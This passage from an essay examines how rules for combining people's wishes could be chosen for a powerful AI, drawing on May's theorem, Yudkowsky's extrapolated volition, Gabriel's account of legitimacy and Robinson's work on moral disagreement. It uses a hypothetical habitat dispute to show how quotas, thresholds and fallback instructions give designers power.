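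But bits measure how many options the designer has, not how much those options matter to people. With the 1.6 bits she has left in the habitat, she can still choose between a disaster for the ten and a small gain for everyone.

Yudkowsky expected the programmers' choices to look nothing like politics. They would concern mathematical viewpoints and optimization targets, and the code would not mention Democrats, Republicans or who rules Australia. Some choices would be arbitrary, such as the starting numbers for a program's random processes, which he joked he would set by rolling dice.

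The dice might change the whole future, but nobody could use them to get what they want. A quota is different because people can often predict whom it will help. The sixty can see, without understanding any code, that a quota of 51 votes suits them better than one of 67. Even a choice that looks purely technical can have predictable winners, as when developers replace individual judgments with the majority's before training a reward model.

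Formal conditions can narrow the choice of rule further. With three voters and one proposal, there are 6,561 possible rules:

| Requirement added | Rules left |
|---|---:|
| The rule gives yes, no or a tie for every combination of votes | 6,561 |
| It treats all voters alike | 81 |
| It treats both options alike | 9 |
| Gaining a vote never hurts an option, and breaks a tie in its favour | 1 |

If the rule treats voters alike, only the number of yes votes can matter. That number can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, with three possible results for each, so 3⁴, or 81, rules remain. If the rule also treats the options alike, the result for three yes votes determines the result for none, and the result for two determines the result for one. That leaves 3², or 9, rules, and May's last condition eliminates all except majority rule.

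This is useful because anyone who rejects majority rule has to say which requirement she rejects. But the step from 81 rules to nine removes every rule that gives the status quo special protection, so anyone who wants vetoes or a two-thirds quota will object to it. With three or more options, a designer who uses only rankings also has to give up one of Arrow's conditions. The argument about rules then becomes an argument about conditions, which people may find easier to settle, since hardly anyone thinks a voter's name should matter, but it is still an argument about values.

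### Agreeing before anyone knows the result

People who disagree about what the AI should do might still agree on how it should find out. Arbital compares this to a dispute between two scientists whose estimates of the electron's mass differ by a factor of a million. Neither would let the other program an AI with his own estimate, and both would dislike a compromise. But they could agree to have the AI apply probability theory, favor simpler hypotheses, and follow the evidence. Such an agreement is easier to reach before the AI has produced an answer.

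Alice and Bob may expect their extrapolated volitions to differ. While the results are unknown, Alice can't easily persuade Carol that the AI should follow Alice's volition instead of Bob's, because Carol would have to believe that Alice's is more likely than Bob's to match her own. Arbital suggests that at that point they might as well extrapolate everyone's.

The comparison with the electron has a weakness. Both scientists think the electron has a definite mass, and each expects the evidence to prove him right. No experiment could reveal the correct quota for the habitat, so people who agree on one in advance must do so because they think it fair or don't know whom it will favour.

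People could agree on the two-thirds rule even if they had a rough idea of which group they were in. Suppose someone thinks she has a probability *p* of being one of the sixty, and otherwise is three times as likely to be one of the thirty as one of the ten. On average, majority rule is worth 4*p* − 5.75(1 − *p*) points to her, and the two-thirds rule is worth 2*p* + 2.5(1 − *p*). She prefers majority rule only if *p* is above about 80%.

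A vulnerable minority is more likely to hold out. Suppose someone thinks she may be one of the ten and, if she isn't, is twice as likely to be one of the sixty as one of the thirty. She prefers unanimity to the two-thirds rule once she thinks the chance that she is one of the ten is at least about 29%. She needs much less evidence to reject the two-thirds rule than someone who expects to be in the majority, because unanimity protects the ten more than it harms the others.

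Real groups often know roughly how much support they have. In Yudkowsky's story about al-Qaeda programmers, the terrorists notice that only a quarter of the world is Muslim, so they advise extrapolating people far enough that, they expect, everyone will accept Islam. An atheist might give the same advice because she expects people to lose their faith. The two could agree on a method while both remained confident, but a group that expected to lose followers would want the AI to extrapolate less. Groups would then fight over how far to extrapolate, even though that sounds like a technical setting.

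People also have to keep to the agreement once they see the result. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build an AI to carry out humanity's extrapolated volition and are horrified to find that its plan includes no glorious deaths in battle. They may put the deaths back in if they can change the plan, but if they refuse to look at it, they may miss an error that turns the world into paperclips. A Last Judge who can only approve or reject the plan has less room to meddle but still holds a great deal of power.

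An early agreement binds people only if somebody can enforce it. Arbital describes the hope that Alice, Bob and Carol can agree now on what Dennis and Evelyn should do with an AI they will build later, and can set up checks to hold them to it. People who never took part could also object that others had bargained on their behalf.

### Who may authorize a rule

Even a good rule may lack authority. Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, rather than the true moral theory. Someone who discovered the true theory probably couldn't convince everyone else of it by evidence and reason. If she built it into a powerful AI anyway, she would be imposing it on people who rejected it.

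Gabriel calls alignment "political not metaphysical", a phrase he adapts from the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls wanted principles for shared institutions that people could accept for their own religious or philosophical reasons. "Political" in this sense is nearly the opposite of "partisan", because rival parties are supposed to be able to accept the same principles.

Gabriel also distinguishes between justifying a principle and making it legitimate. Good reasons can justify a principle that nobody has approved, but it can also become binding if people actively endorse it through a democratic process. He thinks legitimacy may not matter for less powerful systems but may be necessary for those that make decisions for a nation or the world. An AI acting on humanity's extrapolated volition would be making decisions for the world.

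Yudkowsky didn't trust people to guess each other's extrapolated wishes, and the designer has to choose the starting rule before any AI exists that could guess them more reliably. This weakens the defense that people would endorse her rule if they knew more.

Actual endorsement is easiest to find for principles that people already share. Gabriel considers human rights a promising candidate because African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all contain support for them. However, support is strongest for rights against violence and interference, which forbid certain acts but don't give an AI a goal. Such a right might protect the ten if plan A destroyed their homes, but it wouldn't settle the choice between plans B and C. Rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance, but fewer people agree on them.

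Shared words can also hide disagreement. Gabriel discusses a survey of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. The documents differed over what these principles meant and how to apply them. Companies had written the largest share, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little representation. Agreement among such documents is weak evidence that the public has authorized anything.

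Rawls's veil of ignorance replaces actual agreement with hypothetical agreement on the principles people would choose if they did not know their own moral beliefs or place in society. Gabriel guesses that they would want AI to be safe and open to human control. He suggests they might also oppose large gaps between those who gain from it and those who lose, and might even insist that it benefit the worst-off people most.

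Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, points out that people can dispute both what they would choose behind the veil of ignorance and whether that choice should bind them. For example, someone might claim that people behind the veil would choose self-driving cars that minimize total harm. Others could doubt this, or say that the hypothetical choice matters less than what people actually want, which may be cars that protect their own passengers. The hypothetical agreement then becomes one more position in the original dispute.

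A vote would provide real endorsement, but someone has to decide who votes and how. Gabriel acknowledges this regress and asks whether individuals or states should be represented. The choice greatly affects who holds power. A compromise in 1787 protected the small American states by giving every state two senators, whatever its population. Those states had good reason to oppose settling the question of representation by a vote weighted by population.

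Countries escape the regress when enough people accept an existing institution as a starting point, but no institution has that standing for a decision about humanity's whole future. Gabriel suggests using public debate to compare proposals and build support for the best ones, without expecting a perfect procedure. A designer who did this would have more authority than one who decided privately, but less than an elected government has over its citizens.

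Gabriel also wants the process to allow for the possibility that most people are badly wrong, as they have been about many past injustices. That aim conflicts with relying on their endorsement. If the public of 1800 had authorized an AI's values, it might have authorized slavery. Extrapolated volition is meant to avoid that, but the same public might have refused to authorize extrapolation had it known the result. A designer can reduce the conflict by asking people to approve a procedure for revising values instead of a fixed list, though people may still judge the procedure by the changes they expect it to make.

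### Negotiating standards instead

People could also negotiate standards for particular uses of AI instead of choosing one rule to combine all their wishes. Self-driving cars would follow the rules of the road, and personal assistants would help their users without harming others. A copyright owner might have a veto over copying her work, even if most people would enjoy the copies. People can accept such standards for different reasons, so nobody has to measure everyone's wishes on a common scale.

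Negotiation also gives powerful people a reason to take part. A government or company is unlikely to build an AI that serves all of humanity impartially if its rivals won't do the same, but it may accept a safety standard that leaves it better off than a conflict would. Where each group's AI hardly affects anyone else, the groups don't need to agree, because each can use its own.

Negotiators still have to settle who takes part and what happens if the talks fail. The outcome of real bargaining also depends on who has power, so a poor country may accept a bad standard because walking away would leave it worse off. We could instead ask what people would agree to from a fair starting position, but somebody would have to define that position, and the agreement would again be hypothetical.

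Negotiation could narrow the conflict over the habitat but not remove it. The hundred people might agree on rules for visitors, noise and litter, and each agreement would leave less for an aggregation rule to decide, but they would still have three incompatible plans for the same piece of land.

Someone who favours negotiated standards can answer that nobody should build a single AI to make such decisions for everyone. The question of authorization then arises earlier, because the public may have views about whether to build the AI as well as which rule it should follow. When a questioner asked Yudkowsky why humanity shouldn't solve its own problems, he said she could assign moral responsibility for the solution to his institute and its donors. Accepting responsibility is admirable, but it doesn't mean that anyone authorized them to build the AI.

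### Which kind of disagreement it is

The right procedure also depends on what people disagree about. Robinson begins with two simple cases. Alice and Bob want to go to the cinema but disagree about whether it is open, so an AI should treat their opinions as evidence and try to find out. Carla and Dan want to take a holiday together, but she wants to ski and he wants to snorkel. No fact makes one of them right, so the AI should look for a fair compromise.

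Moral disagreements are harder to classify. Emma thinks people with money to spare must give up their holidays and donate to charity, and Fred thinks they have no such duty. Both would like to keep going on holiday. Robinson assumes that one of them is right, so their disagreement involves more than preferences. An AI could apply a moral principle, seek a compromise, or treat people's opinions as evidence about what is right. Robinson observes that writers on AI have proposed all three with little argument for choosing one over the others.

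These approaches favour different rules. Suppose the hundred people disagree about whether it is wrong to develop the whole habitat. An AI looking for evidence would consider how reliable they are and whether they reached their views independently, and would ignore how much the ten stand to lose. An AI looking for a compromise might use the Nash solution, which here is a lottery between plans B and C. An AI applying a principle might forbid plan A because it destroys people's homes, however many people approve of it.

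People can disagree about this classification too. The ten may say plan A is wrong, while the sixty say the ten merely dislike it. If the designer seeks a compromise, she treats the objection as a preference, so the ten may feel she has already decided against them.

Robinson argues that the choice among these approaches is best framed in terms of moral risk, roughly the danger of doing wrong when one doesn't know what is right. In the habitat example, the designer would consider how each rule could go wrong. Under majority rule, the ten might lose 200 points in total. Unanimity prevents that, but it leaves the hundred people with 110 points in total when plan B would have given them 220.

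To compare those mistakes, she has to decide how much worse it is to cause a disaster than to miss a benefit, and people disagree about that too. She also chooses the risk that others bear. Robinson simplifies the problem by assuming that everyone knows who is affected and that each person has equal weight. These assumptions leave Baum's question of standing unanswered.

### Who decides what happens when agreement fails

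A scheme that appeals to everyone's idealized wishes can still give special power to its builders. Arbital suggests the following procedure in case a selfish majority would let people mistreat artificial beings, even after reflection, and the AI's builders are among the minority who object:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone's volition.
2. It extrapolates the volition of the project's contributors, weighted by how much each contributed, and they can only approve or reject the first result.
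3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again but leaves out the parts of people that would ignore others' welfare if they had unchecked power.
4. The contributors vote on the new result, and if they reject that too, the AI shuts down.

The contributors can veto the result but can't rewrite it, and the AI removes any wish to reject it in the hope of getting something better. Arbital defends the veto on the grounds that fairness doesn't oblige people to run something they would regret having built. This is a good reason to let them stop work, but a weaker reason to give larger donors a larger share of the veto, because the size of a donation doesn't show that the donor understands or bears more of the consequences. People who contributed nothing would have no veto, though they would also have to live with the result.

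Builders can also gain power by writing the instruction that applies when people don't agree. Suppose a company tells its AI to follow the consensus that humanity's moral traditions would reach after reflection, and to follow the company's own ideals if the traditions would not reach one. The company also has to say how much agreement counts as a consensus, and the more agreement it requires, the more decisions it leaves to its own ideals.

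| Agreement required | Outcomes the consensus rules out | What the company's ideals decide |
|---:|---|---|
| 60% | B, C and the default | Nothing |
| 90% | C and the default | A or B |
| 100% | The default | A, B or C |

A high threshold for agreement restrains an AI that does nothing when people disagree. In this case, though, the company decides when people disagree, so a high threshold gives the company more control. An instruction to respect only the deepest and widest agreement could therefore leave the company choosing almost everything.

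The company could instead make inaction the fallback, though that would favour people who like things as they are. It could let the public write the fallback, though the public would need a rule for deciding what to write. At the least, it could announce the threshold before estimating what people would agree on, so that nobody could choose a threshold to get a particular result.
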